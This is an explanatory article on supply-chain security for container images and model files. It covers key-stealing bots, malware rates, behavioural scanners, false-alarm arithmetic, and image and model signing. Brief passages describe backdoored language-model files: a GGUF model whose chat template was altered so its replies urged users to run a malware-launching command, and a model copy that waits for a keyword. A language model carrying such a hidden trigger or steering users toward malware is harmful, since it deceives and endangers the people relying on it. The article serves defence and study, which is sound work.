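In November 2026, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published an experiment on who looks for keys leaked in container images. They uploaded 300 copies of the official nginx image to eight registries over four months, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds*. Each copy contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researchers didn't advertise the images.

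The first round put 100 images on Docker Hub. The median time before someone used an image's AWS key was 51 seconds, and the fastest was under eight. Every key was used within 15 minutes. These times describe only Docker Hub. The second round spread 200 images over all eight registries.

The researchers worked out how the bots probably do this. A bot watches Docker Hub's public list of recently updated images, downloads each new image's manifest and build history, and uses them to guess which layers contain keys. It then downloads only those layers and searches their files, all within a few seconds.

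The researchers had also hidden alarms in the images, set to go off if anyone built on an image, ran it or opened a command shell inside it. None went off in the first round, and only three did in the second.

Almost every bot first checked with AWS whose key it had, and about half of the addresses did nothing more. The OpenAI keys went mostly unused for weeks after some early tests, until someone emptied the account in less than a day with a single key. The researchers suspect that thieves test keys and then sell them. Nobody used the keys with restricted permissions to run a model.

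An author who publishes an image containing a key should therefore assume that somebody has already stolen it, and revoke it at once. Monitoring downloads would reveal the theft too late, because Docker Hub's counter runs five to six minutes behind. Model images are at risk because an author may need a Hugging Face token to download private weights during the build, and the token can end up in the image.

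The experiment gives a reason to distrust download counts, since bots can download an image that no person has heard of. It doesn't measure the danger of malicious images, because the decoys were harmless and the bots almost never ran them. A hostile image can normally harm only someone who runs it or builds on it, so the 51 seconds are not an estimate of how soon one would harm someone. The experiment also can't show how many published images are hostile.

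The researchers suggest that registries scan images for keys at upload and warn the author, and that Docker Hub restrict public access to its list of new images. Scanning at upload would help careless authors without affecting anyone else, but registries would need to filter out false findings, or authors would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### How many images are malicious?

Estimates of the share of images that are deliberately harmful differ by a factor of about 80. *Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub* (Liu et al., 2020) reported 42 malicious images among 2.2 million. Prevasio (2020), a security start-up, ran 4 million images in isolation and classed 6,432 as malicious or potentially harmful.

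The most frequently quoted figure comes from the security company Sysdig, which reported 1,652 malicious images among more than 250,000 in 2022. According to Programmer DD's *Hidden Threats in Docker Hub*, Sysdig excluded official images and those from verified publishers. The largest group, 608 images, contained software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. Another 281 contained embedded keys, which attackers may have planted to regain access or authors may have left in by mistake.

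| Study | Images | Counted as malicious | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | 2,227,244 | 42 | 2 |
| Prevasio, 2020 | About 4 million | 6,432, including "potentially harmful" | 160 |
| Sysdig, 2022 | More than 250,000 | 1,652, including 281 with embedded keys | 660 at most |

The figures differ partly because the teams counted different things. Prevasio defined its category loosely, and Sysdig excluded the images least likely to be malicious from its sample. The figures are also old, and attackers have changed their methods since. The figures are best treated as historical evidence for a plausible range.

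Some larger numbers are misleading. In April 2024, JFrog announced that it had found millions of malicious repositories on Docker Hub. Docker (2024) explained that these repositories contained no images, only web pages with harmful links in their descriptions, and that JFrog had found no malicious container images.

Even if few images are bad, they can do a lot of harm because some are popular. Flare's *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub* describes images that mined cryptocurrency for years and collected millions of downloads. Some used AI themes to attract developers. The tampered Trivy images would barely affect any of these counts, because they were a handful among millions and were online for only hours.

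### Watching a model while it runs

Most scanners for malicious models look for patterns. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan both compare the functions named in a model file with a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade this check by using an unlisted function with the same effect. The check also flags harmless files, because ordinary models use some of the listed functions. The YARA matches in the study of five model-sharing platforms had a similar problem.

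A third type of scanner runs the suspect code in isolation and monitors what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents one called ModelShield. It loads a model and gives it a made-up input, such as a random picture, while a small program in the Linux kernel records the resulting system calls.

Loading a model causes thousands of ordinary system calls, so ModelShield has to identify those caused by the model itself. It wraps the functions that load and run models, and labels every system call made while one of those functions is active, including calls from any new processes it starts. ModelShield then compares the labelled calls with 195 attack patterns, most of which require several steps. For example, a model counts as stealing a password file only if it opens the file, reads it, connects to an outside server and sends a similar amount of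 data.

Ali and Case tested ModelShield and several other tools on a published collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | List of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Several kinds of pattern | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | List of permitted functions | 84 | 51 |
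| DynaHug | Watches loading, compares with normal models | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Watches loading and use, matches attack sequences | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious files, or 44%. Of those 37, 28 could do no harm. One was harmless and mislabeled, four were broken, and 23 did nothing damaging when they ran, such as the 16 that only printed a message. The other nine needed Windows or a missing package. Excluding the 28 files that could do no harm, ModelShield caught 47 of 56, and 52 after the researchers installed the missing packages. But an attacker could exploit the same weakness by writing code that does nothing harmful unless it finds a particular program or receives a particular input. ModelShield would probably have missed Wiz's copy of GPT-2, which waited for a keyword.

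Watching behaviour worked much better against disguised code. The researchers tested the tools on 25 pickle files that hid the same kind of theft in different ways. ModelScan caught 9, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19. ModelShield caught all 25, because the disguises changed how the code arrived but not what it did. It also caught four attacks that misused TensorFlow's own operations.

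The researchers then scanned 145,000 models uploaded in spring 2026, 105,000 of them to Hugging Face. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One opened a remote command line for the attacker, and no scanner had flagged it in the three days since its upload. PickleScan recognised 23 of the 41 and ModelAudit 38.

That comparison favors ModelShield, since the 41 are the ones it found. Ali and Case made a fairer check by running the other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspecting everything those scanners flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. Ali and Case conclude that using both methods is best.

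### Would this work on a whole image?

Much of ModelShield's accuracy depends on testing model files. It supplies its own copy of Python and machine-learning libraries and relies on them being free of tampering. In a model container image, the author supplies both. Hostile code could run in a start script or a Python start-up file before any model loads, and ModelShield's wrappers would probably not label it.

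The rules would also have to change. A weights file has almost no legitimate reason to start a command shell or contact a server, so either action strongly suggests that the file is malicious, but an image's start script may do both every time it runs. *Uncontained Danger* (2025) describes a system that started images from a set of 200,000 and recorded their network traffic. Of the images evaluated, 13% depended on something outside the image. Rules that raised no false alarms on 252 model files would probably raise many on ordinary images.

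Size is a smaller obstacle. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, but it accepts files only up to 5 GB and stops after five minutes. Large language models exceed the size limit, and some would exceed the time limit. Prevasio's scan shows that running millions of images is possible, though most of those were probably ordinary software that needs no GPU.

Some of ModelShield's design would carry over to container images. A program in the host's kernel can record what any ordinary container does, whatever is inside it. Requiring a whole sequence of steps, from reading a secret to sending data out, before flagging an attack would also make sense for images. But nobody has published error rates for such a system on model container images, so ModelShield's figures are not evidence of how well one would work.

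A company testing a single image has an easier option, adapted from the Stony Brook experiment. It can run the image on an isolated machine with decoy keys for services that the server doesn't need, send it realistic requests and wait to see whether anyone uses the keys. A legitimate caption server has no reason to use a decoy AWS key, so any use of it is close to proof of theft. If nobody uses the keys, that is much weaker evidence that the image is safe, because the code may wait before stealing them or the thief may wait before using them.

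### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

A quarter of the files in Ali and Case's test collection were malicious, but on Hugging Face they found only about 40 malicious models per 100,000. A scanner that performs well on the test collection can therefore be nearly useless on Hugging Face, because most of the models it flags there may be harmless.

In the test, PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious files and raised false alarms on 6.3% of the harmless ones, and 83% of its alarms were correct. If it scanned 100,000 models, 40 of them malicious, with the same error rates, it would catch about 38 of the 40 but also flag about 6,300 harmless models. A reviewer would have to examine roughly 170 flagged models, on average, to find a malicious one.

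Ali and Case checked 10,000 models with the other scanners, which together flagged 565. Eight were malicious, and the other 557 were harmless but used a function on one of the lists.

The table shows how many alarms would be correct if a better scanner caught 90% of malicious items. It uses the malicious rates from the studies above and three possible false-alarm rates.

| Malicious per 100,000 | Source of the rate | False alarms on 1% | On 0.1% | On 0.01% |
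|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Liu and colleagues, images | 0.2% correct | 2% correct | 15% correct |
| 40 | Ali and Case, models | 3% correct | 26% correct | 78% correct |
| 160 | Prevasio, images | 13% correct | 59% correct | 94% correct |
| 660 | Sysdig, images | 37% correct | 86% correct | 98% correct |

Most alarms from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would be wrong, even if bad images were as common as Sysdig found. A registry needs a false-alarm rate closer to 0.01% before its staff can act on every alarm.

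It takes a large test to show that a scanner rarely raises false alarms. ModelShield raised none on 252 files, which is encouraging, but a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would get the same result about one time in thirteen. The larger scan, of 145,000 models, is better evidence. A 1% rate would have produced about 1,450 false alarms, but Ali and Case describe 41 confirmed malicious models and no false alarms.

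Some attacks are rare on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models from two attackers. GGUF is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. One attacker had hidden a Windows remote-control program after the end of the model's data, in a part of the file that the software loading the model never reads. The attacker later changed the model's chat template, the rules that format each conversation, so that the model's responses included a request to run a command that would start the program.

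A scanner with a false alarm rate of only 0.01% would have wrongly flagged about 327 of those repositories, alongside the five real finds. An exact check avoids many of these false alarms. A GGUF file's header gives the position where the model's data ends, so a tool can look for anything beyond it instead of guessing whether code is suspicious.

Düzgün searched for attacks in one file format, which many of the repositories don't contain, and counted only models that were still online that day, so five in 3.27 million is not the overall rate of malicious models. Ali and Case looked for other attacks and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164 that they scanned on Hugging Face up to August. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times, but that doesn't prove 2,428 victims, despite the title, because Hugging Face counts downloads and not people. None of the five was a container image.

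The attacker uploaded the models first and switched on the harmful template later, so a scan at upload would have found only a harmless template. Operators who scan a model or an image should record its exact revision or digest and run only that version.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company than for a registry. A company that scans 50 images a year with a 1% false-alarm rate will get about one false alarm every two years, which an engineer can investigate. If 40 in 100,000 of the images it considers are malicious and the scanner catches 90% of those, about 4 in 100,000 of the images that pass will still be malicious. The real improvement is probably smaller, since attackers can test their images against public scanners before publishing them. The company should scan photo-captioner, but a clean result doesn't justify giving it an identity with broad permissions or unrestricted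 network access.

Registries can also look at the circumstances of an upload. According to WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, Docker caught the altered KICS images in 83 minutes, after reviewers noticed that the new version matched no release in the project's source code. This check works even if the malicious code is new, but it depends on publishers keeping a trustworthy record of how they built each image.

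## What does a signature prove, and who checks it?

A signature is a cryptographic statement that a particular identity approved a particular digest. A publisher can sign an image, and can also sign the record of how it built the image so that nobody can change the record unnoticed. Signatures are a good defence against attackers who steal a registry password and upload a malicious image under the publisher's trusted name. But they protect only people who check them, and few people who download images seem to.

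### How signing works

Signing uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can check those signatures with the public key.

When a build finishes, the build system computes the image's digest. A signing tool then signs the digest and stores the signature in the registry beside the image. Because the digest depends on every byte of the image, the signature covers the whole image. Docker (2026) recommends two signing tools, Sigstore's Cosign and the Notary Project's Notation.

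The recipient's software should check the image before starting it. It looks up the tag's digest in the registry, fetches the signatures for that digest and verifies them with the public key. It must then compare the signer with the one it expects, because attackers can sign images with their own keys. It should start the image by digest rather than by tag, because someone could point the tag to a different image after the check.

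The comparison should be exact. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to accept only signatures from one release workflow on one branch of one repository, and warns against looser patterns that would match others.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

A private key that a publisher uses for years is worth stealing, because a thief can sign anything with it until all users stop trusting it. The build system needs the key for every release. After the October attack, LiteLLM replaced its key and told users to trust the old one only on images from before the malicious release.

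Sigstore lets publishers sign without keeping a private key. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The build job logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub, and receives a token that identifies the job. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to a certificate authority, a service that certifies identities. The authority returns a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the job's identity. The tool signs the digest, records the signature and certificate in a public log, and can then discard the private key. Users check the signature against an identity, such as a specific GitHub repository's release workflow.

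Sigstore's log, Rekor, arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier root could detect it. To prove that the log contains an entry, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root, about 20 of them for a log with a million entries.

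Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues connected these parts to a Kubernetes cluster in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026). Their design admits an image only if it passes four checks.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the image's digest | An image that someone changed or swapped |
| A trusted authority issued the certificate, and the certificate names a signer on the operator's list | Images that strangers signed |
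| A proof places the signature in the public log | Signatures that the publisher could never notice |
| The log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid | Use of a key after its certificate expired |

An attacker who takes over an identity on the operator's list passes all four checks. The log still helps, because the malicious signature appears there under the publisher's identity, where the publisher can notice it. A publisher that reads the log every hour could notice the signature up to an hour after it appears, or half an hour on average. In the system that Fotiou and colleagues built, entries also took about 12 minutes to appear in Rekor.

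Operators can use this by waiting before they accept a new image. The wait should be longer than the publisher's checking interval and reaction time combined. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases of JavaScript and Python packages, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting a day would have kept out 36 of them, as well as LiteLLM's malicious October images. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime.

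### Recording where an image came from

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced an image, unlike the free-text label on photo-captioner. Suppose now that photo-captioner's publisher is honest and signs its releases. In simplified form, the registry would hold these two records beside the image:

```
SIGNATURE
Digest     sha256:9f3c...
Signer     release workflow of caption-lab/photo-captioner, main branch
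Issuer     GitHub

PROVENANCE ATTESTATION
Digest     sha256:9f3c...
Source     caption-lab/photo-captioner
Commit     7c1e02d
Builder    GitHub's build service
```

The build service usually writes the attestation itself, so a thief with only the publisher's registry password can't forge one. The user still has to check that the attestation names the expected source repository, because the altered KICS images also carried a build record, which named the attacker's own repository. A program should make this comparison, because people can overlook a difference as small as the single hyphen in LiteLLM's October attack.

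These records don't cover the route from the build to the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which registry distributed it. This omission is mostly an advantage, because users can check an image from any mirror. But a valid signature also doesn't show that an image is current. Someone who can move a tag could point it at an old release with a known flaw, and that release's signature would still pass.

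### A stolen password and a moved tag

Suppose an attacker steals the registry password of photo-captioner's honest publisher, as happened to the publisher of KICS, and moves the tag "v2" to a malicious image. Four companies use photo-captioner.

The first company pulls it by tag. It runs the attacker's code the next time one of its machines downloads "v2".

The second company recorded the digest of the image it tested last month, and its machines request that digest, so they keep getting the old image. The company is at risk when it upgrades, because it may look up the digest behind the new tag and record the digest of the attacker's image. Docker warned after the Trivy attack that using digests alone is not enough.

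The third company pulls by tag but requires a signature from the publisher's release workflow. The attacker can upload images but can't log in to GitHub as that workflow, so the company's cluster refuses the new image.

The fourth company requires the signature and checks that the source repository in the attestation matches the real one. It too refuses the image, and it has some protection against a stronger attacker who can also start the publisher's release workflow.

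| How the company gets the image | Attacker has the registry password | Attacker can also start the release workflow |
|---|---|---|
| By tag | Runs the malicious image | Runs the malicious image |
| By a digest it recorded earlier | Keeps the old image | Keeps the old image |
| By tag, with a signature check | Refuses the malicious image | Runs the malicious image |
| By tag, with checks on the signature and the build source | Refuses the malicious image | Refuses it if the build used a different repository; runs it if the attacker changed the real source code |

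The best routine is for the company to check the signature and source at each upgrade, record the digest, and run only that digest until the next upgrade. The company also has to schedule upgrades, because requesting an image by digest always returns the same version.

The example assumes that the attacker doesn't have the publisher's signing key. Many publishers keep the key in the same build system as the registry password, so an attacker who breaks in may get both. Short-lived certificates remove the need to store a long-term key, but an attacker who controls the build job can still request a certificate.

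### Signing the weights

A signature on a model container image covers any weights inside it, but a model that the server downloads at start-up needs its own signature.

Signing a model is awkward because a model can consist of many large files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing tool hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces the model can process), then signs the list of hashes once. If someone replaces a file, its hash no longer matches the list and the check fails. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers can sign with a stored key, a company certificate or Sigstore.

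The user's machine has to read the whole model to check its signature. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a 131 GB signed version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, and a server that repeated the check at every start would take noticeably longer to become ready. Signing also doesn't change what happens when the model loads, so a signed pickle file can run hidden code just as an unsigned one can.

### Signed malware

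A signature can't show that code is harmless. The publisher of a hostile photo-captioner could sign it, record the signature in the public log and attach a truthful attestation. The image would then pass every check in the table for any company that trusted the publisher. Signing therefore helps most with publishers that a company already knows and has reason to trust.

A signature also cannot show that the signer was in control. LiteLLM (2026) writes that its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. The company had already started signing its images after the March attack. Its chief executive, Dholakia, had also announced in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that release tags could no longer be changed and that publishing to PyPI would not use long-lived credentials. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed with short-lived certificates instead of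 a stored key. This is an improvement, but it would probably not have stopped the October attackers, who got the real pipeline to make the release.

Santos-Grueiro found that other attackers had also published malicious code through projects' own approved workflows, in 119 versions of 46 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The evidence for these versions looked as good to a user's software as the evidence for genuine ones.

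### Names that change hands

A name can also pass to a new owner. Unit 42 calls this problem Model Namespace Reuse and tested it on Hugging Face, where a model's name consists of its author's account name and a title. After an author deleted an account, anyone could register its name and upload a different model under the old title. Software that requested the model by name would then download the new owner's model.

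If the author deletes the account, requests for the model fail until someone else registers the name, so users have a chance to notice. If the author transfers the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and requests go to that person's model instead. Users see no interruption and don't have to change any code, so they have no reason to check.

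Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models in a few steps. Unit 42 found that several models Google still marked as verified had authors whose accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that opened a remote command line. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they got into the container that served it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the code ran with the permissions of the customer's endpoint.

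They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim, sometimes in default settings or example notebooks. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also offered vulnerable models. A company could therefore receive a malicious model through a catalogue it trusted without visiting Hugging Face.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now searches daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 advises users to request an exact revision of a model, copy important models into storage they control, and search their code for model names. Requesting an exact revision is the simplest protection, because the newcomer's repository won't contain it and the download will fail.

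A signature check would help if the user's software expects an identity that the account's new owner can't obtain, such as an email address at the original company, but not if it accepts any signature from the account with the right name. Even an email address can be taken over if its domain lapses and someone else registers it.

### Who signs

NVIDIA has signed all its own container images in its NGC catalogue since July 2023, according to its *NGC Catalog User Guide*. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has also signed all its own models there since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format, and calls it the first major model hub to do so. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, but users have to verify the signatures themselves.

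NVIDIA's instructions for container images use a stored key and tell users of recent versions of Cosign to skip the public log. This is simpler, but someone who stole the key could sign an image without leaving a public trace.

IBM signs its Granite language models through Sigstore and tells users to check that the signature came from a particular IBM address. The check fails if a user has added, removed or changed any file.

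Docker's original signing system, Docker Content Trust, dates from 2015 and relies on unmaintained software. Docker (2025) announced that certificates for its Official Images, a selected set of popular images, would begin to expire that August, and promised a replacement. Its 2026 notice directs people who relied on those signatures to Docker Hardened Images, a separate catalogue of images that Docker builds from source and publishes with signatures and provenance attestations. The Trivy attack in March did not affect this catalogue because the stolen credentials did not allow uploads to it.

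Smaller publishers vary. LiteLLM has signed the images it puts on GitHub's registry since version 1.83.0, but not older ones.

### Who checks

Ordinary downloads from Docker Hub used Docker Content Trust only if the user had turned it on, and fewer than 0.05% did. That figure leaves out people who use Cosign or Notation, so it isn't the share of all downloads that are checked, but it is a good indication of how rarely people use a check that is optional and off by default. Docker will shut the system down on 8 December 2026.

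Kapelinski and colleagues used a scanner that reported "content trust off" for 98.0% of popular Docker Hub images. The scanner checked a configuration setting, so this figure is not the share of images that were unsigned.

Kubernetes needs an extra program to check signatures. Several are free, but operators have to install one and write its rules. The table describes the options on common platforms. "Ask" again marks a point to settle with the provider.

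| Where the image runs | Signature check |
|---|---|
| Docker on one machine | Off by default; the user can run Cosign or Notation by hand |
| Kubernetes | Optional, through programs such as Kyverno, Sigstore Policy Controller, Ratify or Connaisseur |
| Azure Kubernetes Service | Optional, for Notation signatures, according to Microsoft |
| Google Kubernetes Engine and Cloud Run | Optional, through Google's Binary Authorization; LiteLLM says it works with stored keys but not with Sigstore's short-lived certificates |
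| Amazon ECS | None built in for Cosign signatures, according to LiteLLM; customers can check in their build pipeline |
| NVIDIA's packaged model servers | Users download the model's signature and check it by hand, according to NVIDIA |
| Replicate, Modal, Runpod, Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, SageMaker AI, Vertex AI | Ask |

The details for Google and Amazon come from LiteLLM, which worked out how its own customers could check its images, so cloud customers should confirm them with the two companies. If a publisher follows current advice and stops signing with a stored key, Google's own tool can't check its signatures.

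Software packages have the clearest data on how often publishers sign, because researchers can read the evidence directly from the registries. Santos-Grueiro found Sigstore-based provenance on 51.4% of the popular npm packages sampled and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones. Every sampled package had released at least four versions in about two and a half years, so the share among all packages is probably lower. Neither figure covers model container images, whose authors are often researchers without a release process.

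### Should the check be compulsory?

A signature check that accepts unsigned images stops almost no attackers, because they can leave the signature off. Kalu and colleagues note that publishers rarely signed under older systems unless they had to, and Docker's figure suggests that users rarely check signatures voluntarily. Rejecting unsigned images would have stopped an attacker who had stolen only a registry password, and would have given publishers a strong reason to sign.

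pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, has tried a compromise. An optional setting refuses any release that has weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Projects that never signed are unaffected, and an attacker can't simply omit the evidence from a project that did. Santos-Grueiro measured the results. The rule blocked 1.6% of installations of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures.

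The rule's benefit was also limited. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages had earlier evidence for the rule to compare. The rule caught 17 malicious releases in reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding their own evidence, because pnpm checks that evidence exists and not whose it is.

Checking who made a signature creates more work. Santos-Grueiro's strictest comparison, which required the signer's full identity to stay the same between releases, raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. This was usually because Sigstore certificates include the name of the code branch or release tag, which can change between releases. Ignoring that part reduced the share to 13.9%. A sensible rule would therefore require the same repository and workflow and allow any release tag, but still limit which branches can sign.

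Key handling is the oldest objection to signing, and short-lived certificates mostly answer it. However, they bring other problems. Kalu and colleagues studied about 3,900 problem reports from five signing projects between 2021 and 2025. Many concerned command-line tools, configuration and signature checking, and the researchers conclude that the new systems move the difficulty to these areas. Reports fell in several of the projects, which may mean that the tools are improving. A mistake in the rules for accepting images can also be dangerous. LiteLLM warns that its example policy accepts an image if any one of the listed keys or identities matches, so if an operator forgets to remove an old key, images signed with it are still accepted.

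Signing is harder to require for community models, because a platform that refused unsigned models would exclude much of what researchers share. The rule would drive away harmless authors without stopping malicious ones, who can sign as easily as anyone else. If a public hub made signing compulsory and accepted the uploader's own account as the identity, the signature would prove little more than that someone had logged in to that account.

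A "Signed" badge could also give users false assurance. Digregorio and colleagues found that practitioners already placed this kind of trust in loading settings because the documentation called them safe. The verified mark on Vertex AI's orphaned models is a small example of how such a label can remain after the facts behind it have changed.

These objections are strong against a universal rule for public hubs but much weaker against a rule that a company sets for its own machines. An engineer can inspect a community image, copy it into the company's registry and sign it under the company's identity. The cluster then starts only images with that signature. The original author doesn't have to sign anything, the company manages one identity instead of dozens, and everyone involved understands that the signature means only that a colleague approved this digest. The main drawback is that the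 company has to protect the signing identity carefully and repeat the inspection for every upgrade.

A model-serving platform gains little by requiring customers to sign their images, because an attacker can open an account and sign a malicious one. It should isolate customers' containers instead. But the platform could itself sign each image at the end of a build and check that signature before starting the image. At Hugging Face, where a build could overwrite other customers' images in the shared registry, this check would have stopped a replaced image from starting, as long as the build itself could not use the signing identity.
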